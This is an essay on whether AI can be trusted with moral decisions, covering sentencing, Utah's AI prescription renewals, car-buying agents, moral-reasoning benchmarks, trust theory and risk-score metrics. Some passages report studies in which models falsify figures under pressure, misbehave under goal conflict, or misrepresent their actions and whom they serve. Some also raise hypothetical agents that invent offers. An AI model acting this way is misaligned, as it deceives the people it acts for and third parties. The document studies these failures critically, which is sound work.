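# Can AI be trusted with morally significant decisions? Sentencing, medical treatment and buying a car for someone

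## What does it mean to hand a morally significant decision to an AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems take part in many decisions with serious consequences for people, including routine ones. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022) gives the examples of software that sorts job applications, helps lenders choose borrowers and blocks a credit card when a purchase looks unusual. An engineer who tunes a fraud filter may never think of the work in moral terms, yet a wrong block can leave a traveler abroad without money. Here, a morally significant decision is any decision that can seriously harm, benefit or wrong someone, whatever the decider has in mind. Delegating such a decision means letting an AI advise on it, make it or carry it out in place of a person.

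Whether it is wise to delegate a decision to an AI depends on the decision. Setting a criminal sentence, choosing a medical treatment and buying a car for someone differ enough to show which features of a decision matter.

### A sentence, a prescription and a car

Suppose a US federal judge has to sentence a man who has pleaded guilty to robbing a bank. The U.S. Code's *Imposition of a sentence* section requires a punishment "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to serve four purposes. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington's *Sentencing Factors* lists them: to punish justly and reflect how serious the offense was, to deter crime, to protect the public from this defendant, and to provide any training or treatment the defendant needs. The judge must also consider the circumstances of the robbery and the man's history. These considerations can favor different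 sentences. A young man with a drug addiction and a long record may need treatment more than prison, but he may also be likely to rob again. The law doesn't assign weights to the four purposes, so most of the judge's job is deciding how much each one should count in this case.

Patients in Utah can already ask an AI to renew a prescription, such as one for blood-pressure tablets. The state announced a pilot with the health technology company Doctronic in January 2026, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described it as the country's first state-approved program to give an AI a legal part in medical decisions about renewals. According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), the patient confirms being in Utah, sends a selfie and a photo ID, and answers a chatbot's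 questions about symptoms, other drugs and changes in medical history. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* explains that the software then checks the prescription history against a national network, screens for allergies and drug interactions, and sends the renewal to the pharmacy if it finds no problem. A patient whom the chatbot turns down can have a free video consultation with a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed, and rules out controlled substances and any change to the treatment plan. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the experiment also included pilots from the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI.

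Renewing a prescription is an easy medical decision, but others are harder. A man with early prostate cancer may have to choose between surgery, radiation and regular monitoring, and doctors may consider all three acceptable. The best choice then depends on how he feels about side effects and about living with an untreated tumor. To make a preference-sensitive treatment choice like this, an AI would need to understand what matters to him as well as his disease.

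Car buyers can also delegate to an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. The company CarEdge sells one that bargains with dealers. The buyer names a car and a price, and the agent handles the calls, texts and emails until the buyer takes over to close the deal, according to WTOP's *Need help buying a car?* (2025). In one purchase described in 6abc's *AI agent helps negotiate car deals, saving buyers time and money*, the agent asked for a total price of $35,195 and settled at $35,800. In a fuller delegation, the user would write "get me a family car for under $36,000", and the agent would pick the model, bargain, sign and pay.

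### Who asks, who is harmed and who agreed

The principal is the person or institution the AI acts for. The cases differ in who the principal is and in how closely the principal's interests match those of the people at risk.

| | Criminal sentence | Medical treatment | Car purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The court, acting for the public | The patient | The buyer |
| Who bears the harm of a bad decision | The defendant and the defendant's family; later victims, if the sentence is too light | Mainly the patient | The buyer's household; other road users; a seller whom the agent deceives |
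| Consent | The defendant cannot decline to be sentenced | The patient can agree, or see a doctor instead | The buyer agrees; the others do not |
| Can anyone undo it? | An appeal can shorten a term but cannot give back time served | A patient can stop a tablet; an operation is permanent | The buyer can resell, usually at a loss; a crash is permanent |

In sentencing, the AI's principal is the court, but the person most at risk is the defendant, who did not choose to use the AI and usually wants a lighter sentence than the court thinks right. An AI could therefore serve the court perfectly and still wrong the defendant.

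In medicine, the patient is both the principal and the one who suffers from a bad decision, but the company that runs the system makes money from it, and a hospital or insurer that installed a similar system would have a budget to protect. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that a physician whose prescription Doctronic renews may not hear of the renewal, and that the company leaves it to patients to pass on the news. Patients in the pilot must be told that they are dealing with an AI, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. The same page gives the shortage of rural providers as a reason for the pilot. That shortage also makes consent less free, because a patient whose nearest doctor is hours away has fewer alternatives to the chatbot than a patient in Salt Lake City.

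How reversible a decision is depends more on the particular decision than on the field. Limiting a prescription renewal to 90 days makes it easier to reverse, because someone has to look at it again within three months. But a missed sign of kidney damage can still cause lasting harm.

### Why a car purchase has a moral side

A car is among the largest purchases a household makes, though most people would call buying one just shopping. An AI agent that overpays by a few thousand dollars, or accepts a loan the buyer cannot repay, leaves the family without money it needed for something else.

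The choice of car also affects strangers. A tall, heavy vehicle protects the people inside it but is more dangerous to pedestrians and people in smaller cars. Automatic braking reduces that danger but may cost extra. The engine largely determines how much the car will emit for as long as anyone drives it. The instruction to find a family car for under $36,000 doesn't say how to weigh any of this, so the agent has to make much of the moral decision itself.

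The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer observes in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (2023) that an AI proposing a medical treatment may have to weigh the patient's pain against the chance of survival. Treating a single patient can therefore involve moral reasoning even when nobody is trading one person's welfare against another's. Conitzer adds, about online advertising, that decisions with a small impact individually add up when a system makes them for millions of users. Similarly, one buyer's choice of a heavier car hardly changes the danger on the roads, but an AI agent that steered a million buyers toward heavier cars could make the roads noticeably more dangerous.

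Letting an AI negotiate a car purchase also affects the seller. CarEdge's agent uses email and phone aliases, and CarEdge promises that dealers never see the buyer's name or contact details. An alias that spares the buyer a month of sales calls doesn't deceive anyone about the deal. But if the agent invented a rival offer of $34,500, it would be lying, and a buyer who would never tell that lie in person might profit from it without knowing.

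### Risk scores, language models and AI agents

The systems that people might use for these decisions work in different ways. A risk score uses recorded facts about a defendant to estimate their chance of reoffending or missing a court date. In the simplest version, its makers search the records of past defendants for facts that correlate with later arrests, such as age or the number of earlier convictions, and give each fact a weight. For a new defendant, the program adds up the weights and converts the total into an estimate. If police rearrested 40 of every 100 past defendants with the same total, the estimated chance of rearrest is 40%. The best-known example is COMPAS, which *Is AI Ready for Morality?* describes as widely used in the US to guide sentencing. Such a score is relevant to one purpose of a sentence, protecting the public, but it doesn't measure what punishment the crime deserves.

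A language model is an AI trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and follows instructions written in ordinary language. It can take in information beyond a fixed list of facts. A judge could give it the whole case file and ask for a sentence with reasons, and a patient could describe a dread of hospitals that medical forms don't cover. This makes a language model harder to check than a simple risk score, which a researcher can run on every combination of the facts it uses, because nobody can list everything that people might type into a language model.

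An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions with little supervision. The car agent repeatedly reads a dealer's reply, works out the next step, sends a message and waits for an answer. How much it can do depends on its tools, the software through which it acts. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish agency, the range of actions an agent can take, from autonomy, the extent to which its designers let it operate without its user. An agent that can only send emails but never checks in with the buyer has little agency and a lot of autonomy. The reverse is true of an agent that has the buyer's bank details but must ask before every step.

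### Three degrees of delegation

People can give an AI more or less control over a decision. It can advise, as when a judge reads a suggested term and then sets the sentence. It can decide subject to review, so that its answer stands unless a person steps in. Or it can decide and act before anyone has looked, for example by sending a prescription renewal to the pharmacy or money from a buyer's account. "Decide" here means that the system's output determines what happens, and implies nothing about a machine's inner life.

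The same system can move from one degree of delegation to another. In the first phase of the Utah pilot, a licensed practitioner has to authorize every request. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, published seven months after the start, reported that the pilot was still in that phase. In the second phase the company is to check 10% of cases, and in the third a random sample. The Freeman Spogli Institute describes different steps, in which doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In both accounts, the doctor's review moves from before the prescription goes out to after. Labels can obscure the degree of delegation. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) calls the system an autonomous AI agent, though in the first phase it could not renew any prescription without a doctor. CarEdge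 lets customers choose whether to "review every message or let it run on autopilot". A risk score normally informs a decision, but it would determine the outcome if a court adopted a rule to detain everyone above a certain number.

Engineers have long drawn up finer scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea machines. Feng and colleagues use five levels, named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Advice sits near the operator end. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The step from consultant to approver matters most for a car buyer. An agent that treats its user as a consultant asks whether a lower monthly payment is worth more to them than better crash protection. One that treats its user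 as an approver proposes one car at one price and waits for approval. The buyer reviews the agent's work in both cases but decides far less in the second, and Feng and colleagues worry that this kind of approval can become rubber-stamping.

An AI can also make part of a decision when it only gives advice. Conitzer's example is the kidney exchange, where software matches donors with patients. A committee could pick from a shortlist of possible matchings, but there are far too many for people to search, so the software has to choose the shortlist. Choosing well may depend on how much weight to give a patient's age or health. Shortlisting five cars out of several thousand raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

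How much to hand over depends partly on why people delegate, and Conitzer's analysis pairs each reason with its risks. People may want speed, lower costs or more decisions than humans could ever make. When there are many decisions and each is small, regularly checking a sample can limit the damage. Prescription renewals may be close to this. In treatment more generally, people may delegate because the AI predicts a drug's effects better than a doctor does, but then the doctor may not understand its reasons well enough to check them. In criminal justice, the appeal is a settled policy that outsiders can test for bias and nobody can bribe. Some of that benefit is lost each time a human overrides the AI's recommendation.

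A user who reads an AI's recommendation has to judge whether it is right. *Assistant or Actor? (2026)* points out that when an agent sends an email itself, the user must also judge whether it should have acted at all. Similarly, a buyer who was still making up her mind would have reason to object if an agent bought a car for her, even at a fair price.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Whether people trust a system is a separate question from whether it is trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. A patient may warm to a chatbot's manner and follow its advice on a matter it handles badly, while a judge may ignore an accurate score.

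For this reason, a rise in public trust is a poor goal. The philosopher Onora O'Neill made this argument about companies and other institutions in O'Neill and Bardrick's *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017). Bernie Madoff's clients trusted him for almost two decades while he defrauded them of billions of dollars, and more trust would only have made things worse. O'Neill wants people to place trust and mistrust well, by judging whether others are reliably honest and competent. Someone using an AI agent to buy a car would need to know whether it reports the dealer's offers truthfully, and whether it bargains well and does so as well for the thousandth buyer as for the first. Philosophers disagree about whether people can trust a machine or only rely on it, as they do an alarm clock, but the buyer needs this information either way.

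Trusting someone also usually means trusting them to do a particular thing. Good reasons for letting an AI renew a blood-pressure prescription don't justify letting it choose between surgery and radiation. The trust needed depends on how much is delegated too. A car buyer who reads every message before the AI sends it needs to trust the AI much less than one who lets it act unsupervised.

When a judge relies on an AI system in sentencing, the defendant bears the risk. The judge may have good reasons to trust the system that the defendant has never seen. Patients who distrust an AI can ask for a doctor, and car buyers can negotiate for themselves, but defendants cannot opt out. The court therefore has a duty both to have good reasons for trusting the system and to show them.

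## How does trusting an AI to decide differ from asking whether it can reason morally?

A court that owes a defendant good reasons for trusting an AI system could point to the system's record or try to show that the system understands what makes a sentence just. The record helps people judge whether the system will decide well often enough, in cases like this one, for them to act on its decisions. Understanding is relevant to whether the system can reason morally, which means working out what is right from the considerations that matter and justifying the answer. In people, deciding well and reasoning well about morality often go together, so a thoughtful and articulate judge gets the benefit of the doubt, but machines can have either ability without the other.

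### Four combinations

A good family doctor reasons well and decides reliably. She can explain why she would leave a slow-growing tumor alone in a man of 85, and patients who take her advice do well. An AI system might match her at a particular task, but to show that, we would need separate evidence about its explanations and about what happened to the patients.

A system can also reason well and act badly. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, gave a small open language model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a story about Dana, who works in a hospital's administration office. The average wait in the emergency room was 38 minutes, and a figure below 30 would earn the hospital a bonus that paid for three jobs, including Dana's. When the model was asked what Dana should do, it consistently chose reporting the true figure, but when it had to act as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20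 of 32 attempts.

Kidney-matching software decides reliably without moral reasoning. Each patient in a kidney exchange has a willing donor whose kidney isn't a match, and the program looks for the swaps that produce the most transplants. It doesn't need to understand why a transplant is worth having or why passing someone over might be unfair. People did the moral reasoning when they chose what the program should maximize.

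Delphi, a research system from 2021, neither reasoned nor decided well on moral questions. It was trained on millions of moral judgments by Americans and gave a short verdict on any action a user typed in. Raters accepted 92.1% of its answers. But Nautilus reported that Delphi gave a favorable verdict on telling a Christian that God does not exist and an unfavorable one on telling a Muslim the same thing. It also labeled a fecal transplant, an effective medical procedure, "disgusting", and labeled doing something disgusting as wrong. Its makers warned people not to use it for moral advice.

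### What tests of moral reasoning have found

Delphi's raters checked its verdicts, but a language model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, or because it has read the same dilemma and the standard answer online. UAB Reporter (2026) described a paper in *Nature* in which the philosopher Joshua May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Performance means giving morally appropriate answers, and competence means giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains the "facsimile problem" raised in the *Nature* paper, which is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

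May and the other researchers propose testing models on unfamiliar cases and then changing the details. Some changes should alter the answer. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie protects a surprise party. Whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday should make no difference. The researchers cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. A sentencing system with this weakness might give someone a longer prison sentence because of a form's layout. May thinks that current systems lack moral competence but that future ones might have it.

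Another problem is that test cases often point out the morally important facts, which in real life may be in the middle of a long email. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) therefore assesses five abilities: noticing the relevant features, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching a coherent judgment and recognizing when information is missing. An AI agent buying a family car, for example, would need to recognize that information was missing if nobody had told it that one of the children uses a wheelchair.

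*MoReBench* (2025) grades a model's reasoning as well as its conclusion. For each dilemma, philosophers wrote a checklist of 10 to 30 points covering what a good analysis should consider and what harmful advice it should avoid. A language model marks which points another model's analysis meets. Leading models met about 60% to 75% of the points, which looked like a poor result.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) reply that this compares essays with checklists. Anyone writing an essay on a dilemma leaves out points they know. Zhu and Lazar had the models write checklists too, for 100 of the dilemmas. Three leading models' checklists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, while their essays had scored 68% to 72%. Many of the philosophers' checklists also broke the benchmark's rule against being too specific. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models'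 scores by an average of 18 points.

These results are strong evidence that language models know which considerations matter, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them, which is the hard part of sentencing. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its essays scored only 54%. Even weak models seem to list considerations well, and a longer list is more likely to include any given point.

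Studies also disagree about how easily irrelevant details distract models. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even when the right answer was fairly clear. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reaches a more favorable view of models' moral competence after testing eight models on variations of 1,000 short cases, although the variations changed how many relevant features the models listed.

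Part of the disagreement is about what "competence" means. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current language models lack competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. A court could accept this and still need to know whether a model gives a defendant's addiction the same weight on every run.

### Acting against one's own judgment

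Dana's story was one of 248 that Reblitz-Richardson used to compare what a model judges to be right with what it does. In each story, a pressure such as a bonus or loyalty to a friend favored the wrong option. The model judged what a third person should do and, in a separate session, took that person's place and chose from the same options. Each story also had a version without the pressure, used to measure how much the answers changed merely because the model was playing a role.

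OLMo-3 chose the option it had judged wrong in 19% of the stories the study kept for this analysis. The study kept these stories partly because the model leaned toward the wrong option in them at least some of the time, so the figure would be lower across all the stories. Pressure accounted for about 10 percentage points, though the margin of error extended down to zero. A finer measure, based on the probability the model gave each option before it answered, showed that pressure had an effect of about 5 points, clearly above zero.

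The model reasoned in writing before judging but had to act by giving a single letter, so some of the gap between its judgments and its choices is the difference between a considered answer and a snap one. Reasoning about the stakes before acting brought its choices closer to its judgments, but also made it more likely to obey written rules when obedience was harmful. The same happened in a further set of stories, where following a rule requiring approval would harm someone who wasn't present.

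Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, then train it further to behave as an assistant, and this second stage made a large difference to the gap. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the research institute Ai2's Tulu 3 share the first stage, but only Meta's model showed the gap. A hospital that had tested one version of a system would therefore need to test the next one too. The models in the study were all fairly small, and larger ones may behave differently.

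People are inconsistent too. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about their values, then had them choose what to do in situations taken from Reddit posts on topics such as work, money and family. The correlation between stated values and choices averaged 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models also made nearly identical choices, whereas the people varied widely. A flaw that all the leading models share could affect patients everywhere, while a bad doctor's habits affect only that doctor's patients, and asking a second model might not reveal the flaw.

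Choosing an option in a story differs from acting. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Lynch and colleagues that gave AI agents harmless business goals and then put them under pressure, for example by changing the company's direction. Models that did well on ordinary safety tests misbehaved once they had autonomy and conflicting goals. In another study by Shapira and colleagues, twenty AI researchers interacted with AI agents for two weeks. The agents systematically misrepresented whom they served, what others knew and what their own actions had achieved. An agent that can discuss the ethics of honesty well could still cost a car buyer money by falsely reporting that it had canceled a deposit.

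### Automating moral decisions without a theory of ethics

Given these failures, it may seem safer to leave all moral decisions to people, an idea Conitzer takes seriously. Logic, probability theory and game theory give programmers precise accounts of good reasoning, and AI systems that prove theorems or play superhuman poker depend on them, but ethics has no mathematical framework that most people accept. Under a simple rule to do the most good overall, a doctor might have to kill a patient with a minor illness to give the organs to several people who would otherwise die. Conitzer also doubts that AI systems could learn ethics from scratch in the environments where developers train them. The most promising approach is for them to learn from human judgments, but those are often flawed.

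Conitzer nevertheless gives seven reasons why people may want to automate decisions with a moral side. People have more chance to catch mistakes in some of these cases than in others.

| Reason to automate | Example | Can people catch mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A self-driving car must brake or swerve around a crash | Not before the harm happens |
| Scale | Choosing which users see a sensitive advertisement | Yes, by regularly checking a sample |
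| Complex optimization | Matching kidney donors with patients | Partly, by comparing the result with a human's proposal |
| Better predictions | Proposing a new drug or an unusual treatment | Poorly, if experts cannot follow the reasons |
| A transparent process | Allocating scarce housing by a fixed policy | Yes, but each override weakens the policy |
| Human weakness | Holding back an unwise email written after a night of drinking | Sometimes, if another person is available |
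| Cost | Choosing which callers to a health hotline speak to a person | Yes, by regularly checking a sample |

Several of these reasons apply even if the machine is no wiser than a person. For example, a passenger who hasn't been watching the road can't take over a car in the second before a crash. Automation can also create moral decisions. If the hotline's callers would be better off speaking to a person but there are too few staff, the system has to choose which callers do. Conitzer aims to explain why others might let AI make these decisions, and doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the risks in any of these cases.

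Conitzer argues that the ethics of kidney exchange can't be left entirely to people, because software has to draw up the shortlist they choose from. Without a moral standard for that shortlist, the software might discard the best matching before a committee saw it. Finding the largest possible number of transplants is already a hard computation, and it may be the wrong goal, since a fair system might also consider whether patients have children to care for.

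This argument shows that such software needs a moral standard, but not that it must understand one. People can supply the standard in advance. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, DeVita summarizes a proposal by the philosophers Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg to combine ethical rules with surveys of what people think should count. Medical compatibility and time on the waiting list would count toward getting a kidney, race and religion would not, and a history of alcohol abuse is disputed. The designers would correct the survey data for bias.

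DeVita objects that people acquire moral knowledge by living among others, and that no amount of survey data can replace this. DeVita's example is an emergency room after a highway pileup, where doctors keep revising their decisions as patients get worse and new ones arrive. The objection is stronger there than in a kidney exchange, where most of the relevant facts fit on a form and nobody has to decide within seconds. But even in the emergency room, the objection is only a reason to expect mistakes. To find out whether a system made more mistakes than doctors do, we would have to compare its decisions with theirs.

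### Trust, betrayal and reliance

Some philosophers would say that nobody can trust a kidney-matching program, even one with a very good record. *Before and beyond trust* explains that, on the philosopher Annette Baier's view, a person who trusts someone becomes vulnerable and depends on the other's goodwill as well as their skill. This is why broken trust can be a betrayal, while a commuter whose elevator breaks down is only disappointed.

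Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies this idea to AI. People can be confident in an AI system, believe it is competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes, but the same is true of an elevator. Trust also requires goodwill, or a commitment that makes it fair to blame the trusted party for a failure. Ryan borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats female staff well only because he fears the law. They can rely on his behavior while the law is in force, but they have no reason to trust him. Ryan argues that AI can't care about the people who depend on it or take responsibility for letting them down. Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, also concludes that AI in medicine can be reliable but not trustworthy.

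Others object that people don't use the word this way. *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to critics of the philosophers Simion and Kelp, points out that people say they trust a new, well-maintained car and distrust a neighbor's old one. A theory on which they are all mistaken needs to explain why. Simion and Kelp think being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations. According to *Beyond the algorithm*, they hold that an AI system's obligations come from its function, meaning what its designers intended it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, also argues that at least one established account of trust allows medical AI to be trustworthy.

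We can't always tell from a system's function whom it will benefit. If a company designed a car-buying agent to steer customers toward dealers who paid a commission, the agent could do exactly what its designers intended and still cheat the buyer. Simion and Kelp would need to say whose purposes count. Ryan's account gives a clearer answer in this case, which is that the company used the software to betray the buyer.

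If trusting someone involves crediting them with goodwill or a commitment, Ryan is right about kidney-matching software. Language models are a harder case. Ryan discusses only AI built for limited tasks and sets more general systems aside as speculative, but people now use one model for legal research, medical questions and shopping. Wider abilities don't show that a model cares about anyone, but comparing it to an elevator is no longer enough to decide whether it can be trusted.

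People sensibly rely on pacemakers, which can't betray them, so the distinction between trust and reliance matters mainly after something goes wrong. Ryan worries that calling a machine trustworthy shifts attention away from the people who built it and chose to use it. A patient harmed when an AI wrongly renews a prescription has a complaint against those people, even if none of them foresaw the mistake.

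### Is a reliable process enough?

Relying on a machine still requires good evidence, which is hard to get when nobody can follow how the machine reaches its answers. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that doctors can still be justified in believing the results of such a machine. They imagine an AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. If a reliable process produces doses that are right most of the time, a doctor has good reason to believe the next one is right too. Doctors similarly use MRI scanners without fully understanding them.

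Evidence that an AI is reliable has to come from outside its own answer. Engineers can check its results against known solutions and experimental data, and test whether those results depend on a questionable simplification. The system's past successes and failures and the judgment of experts also matter. Durán and Jongsma put less faith in software that explains another system's decisions. A heat map may show which part of a mole led a program to diagnose cancer, but a doctor then needs a reason to believe the heat map is accurate.

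A doctor can be justified in believing an AI's prediction without being justified in acting on it. Suppose a reliable program detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups accept the prediction and want to keep the baby safe, but the program's reliability doesn't settle which risk to take. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to discuss the options with patients or their families. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Durán and Jongsma, focuses on this gap between justified belief and justified action.

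Reliability also depends on where people use a system. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, differed in reliability between a New York cancer center and a Copenhagen hospital. Similarly, if a language model's moral judgments change with the wording of a question, good results on one hospital's intake form may not carry over to another's.

Durán and Jongsma's argument doesn't refute Ryan's, because a doctor could be justified in believing the chemotherapy program's results and still agree that the program owes the patient nothing. Ryan's argument is a reason to make sure that someone answers for the dose, not a reason to reject it.

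### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) discuss autonomous weapons and argue that moral judgment can't be reduced to a list of rules that a machine could follow. They also argue that even if a machine made the same choices as a morally good person, it wouldn't make them for the right reasons, and that this would make the choices themselves morally defective.

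Two judges could each sentence a robber to five years for different reasons. One thinks five years fits the crime and the man's history. The other despises the man's accent and would have given him five years whatever the law said. The sentence is the same, but the second judge has wronged him, which supports the idea that reasons matter as well as results.

A decision made without any motive is not necessarily as bad as one made from a bad motive. People accept lotteries for scarce school places, even though the winners are picked at random, because the people who chose to use a lottery had good reasons. Similarly, if the designers of a kidney exchange chose its goal for good reasons and the software follows that goal faithfully, a patient who misses out has no obvious ground for complaining that the software lacks good motives. A defendant may have a stronger claim to a decision from someone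 who respects him, but that claim concerns the court's legitimacy as well as the machine's abilities.

In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) distinguishes original decisions, such as a sport's governing body writing the rules, from derivative ones, such as a referee applying them. Alrawashdeh argues that computers could make derivative decisions, because responsibility would usually trace back to the people who made the rules. They should not make original ones, because they can't grasp the weight of moral reasons and nobody would be answerable. The distinction fits kidney exchange well. But Alrawashdeh counts judges among those who apply rules, even though a US judge has to weigh the purposes of a sentence against one another, so letting a computer decide a sentence would give it part of an original decision.

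The right reasons also matter because they affect later decisions. The judge who despised the robber's accent reached a fair sentence by luck, and might punish the next defendant with that accent too harshly for stealing a sandwich. In their *Nature* paper, May and colleagues similarly argue that an AI's moral competence is likely to be the best evidence that it will keep behaving well across a large number of cases. If so, even a patient who cares only about results has a reason to care how the AI reaches its decisions.

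### When reliability depends on moral reasoning

A system can decide well without moral reasoning if people have already agreed what a good decision is, new cases resemble its past ones, and its inputs include everything that matters. Kidney matching comes close to meeting these conditions, as does renewing a routine prescription within strict limits. When any of the conditions fails, a good track record is weaker evidence that the system will decide the next case well.

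This can happen when a new kind of case comes up. Suppose a patient renewing her blood-pressure tablets tells the chatbot that they are really for her brother, who has no insurance. A program that checks only for allergies and drug interactions would find nothing wrong with her answers. A pharmacist would realize that the person taking the drug has never been examined, and might also help the brother find a clinic. Designers can add a rule about sharing tablets once they know of the problem, but they can't list every such problem in advance.

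Conflicts between values raise a different problem, because a record can show how often babies with a certain risk score developed sepsis, but not how many unnecessary courses of antibiotics are worth one prevented infection. Software can apply an answer that people have already settled on. Without one, any recommendation to treat or wait depends on a moral judgment, and someone needs to be able to examine the reasons for it. The trade-off can also differ from patient to patient, so the system may need to understand what each patient values. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes that language models remain inconsistent when values conflict, which is when a doctor would most need consistent reasoning from them.

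Instructions can also leave out what matters most. An AI agent looking for a family car under $36,000 might learn that a dealer gives $1,000 off to veterans. The buyer isn't a veteran, and never told the agent not to lie because it didn't seem necessary. A rule against false statements would prevent that lie, but it wouldn't stop the agent from choosing a cheaper car with an unrepaired airbag. Adding more rules can backfire if the agent follows them when they no longer serve their purpose, as OLMo-3 tended to do when following a rule harmed someone who wasn't present. If the buyer had told the agent to accept any offer under $33,000 immediately, the agent would need to recognize the airbag as a reason to stop and ask the buyer.

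## How can anyone tell whether an AI decides well?

A risk score can predict accurately without improving a court's decisions. Its seller might report that it correctly predicted whether defendants would return to court in 90% of past cases, but the court's own judges may already predict better, or they may see the score and decide exactly as before.

### Three questions about one system

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, separate three questions about AI in criminal courts: whether the system predicts well, whether it predicts better than people without help, and whether people make better decisions when they have it. The questions resemble the stages of drug testing, in which early trials check safety, medium-sized trials compare the drug with a placebo or the current best treatment, and large trials measure how much it helps patients.

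Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A score can predict better than chance but worse than a judge, and even a score that predicts better than the judge changes nothing if the judge ignores it. A system that does worse than people can still help them. Suppose a radiologist finds 90 of 100 tumors and a program finds only 80, but those 80 include the 10 that the radiologist misses. Together they could find all 100, provided the radiologist can tell the program's correct findings from its false alarms.

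The most important question depends on how much people delegate. When a judge has the final say, it is whether the AI improves the judge's decisions. If an AI agent buys a car without anyone checking, there is no human decision to improve, so the buyer needs to know whether the AI chooses better than she would have.

### Accuracy, AUC and calibration

Accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out to be right, can mislead when the predicted event is rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a program that always predicts good behavior is right more than 95% of the time. Such a program is useless because it never identifies anyone who will reoffend. A risk score also gives a probability, so someone has to choose the cutoff above which it counts as a prediction that the defendant will reoffend. A lower cutoff flags more of the people who would reoffend,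 but also more of those who wouldn't.

A measure called AUC, short for "area under the curve", doesn't depend on a cutoff. It is the chance that the program gave a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and an AUC of 1 means that every defendant who reoffended scored above every defendant who didn't.

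A program can have a high AUC while its probabilities are badly wrong, because the AUC depends only on the ranking. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) show this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is cancerous. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged. But a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then be given a probability below 1%, and a doctor who believed it would advise against the extensive surgery she needed.

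A program is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the event happens, so that about 10% of the people it gives a 10% chance of reoffending do reoffend. In a test on 894 women, ADNEX had a high AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. Good calibration isn't enough by itself either, because a program that gave every defendant the average rate of reoffending would be well calibrated but wouldn't help a judge tell one defendant from another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few studies of criminal risk scores report calibration.

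### From a good prediction to a good decision

Van Calster and colleagues argue that even a high AUC and good calibration don't show that doctors should use a model, because that also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Doctors using ADNEX are commonly advised to choose extensive surgery when the chance of cancer is at least 10%. This cutoff makes sense if failing to give extensive surgery to a woman with cancer is nine times as bad as giving it to a woman with a benign tumor.

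Compared with giving all 894 women the extensive operation, following ADNEX would miss 20 of the 434 cancers but spare 296 women an operation they didn't need. At nine to one, sparing 296 women is worth catching about 33 cancers, so following the model is better. A doctor who put the ratio at nineteen to one would value the same benefit at about 16 cancers, fewer than the 20 missed, and should use a lower cutoff. Clinicians from different countries suggested cutoffs anywhere from 5% to 40%. Across that whole range, ADNEX did better than both giving everyone the extensive operation and giving it to no one, which is much better evidence for using it than the AUC.

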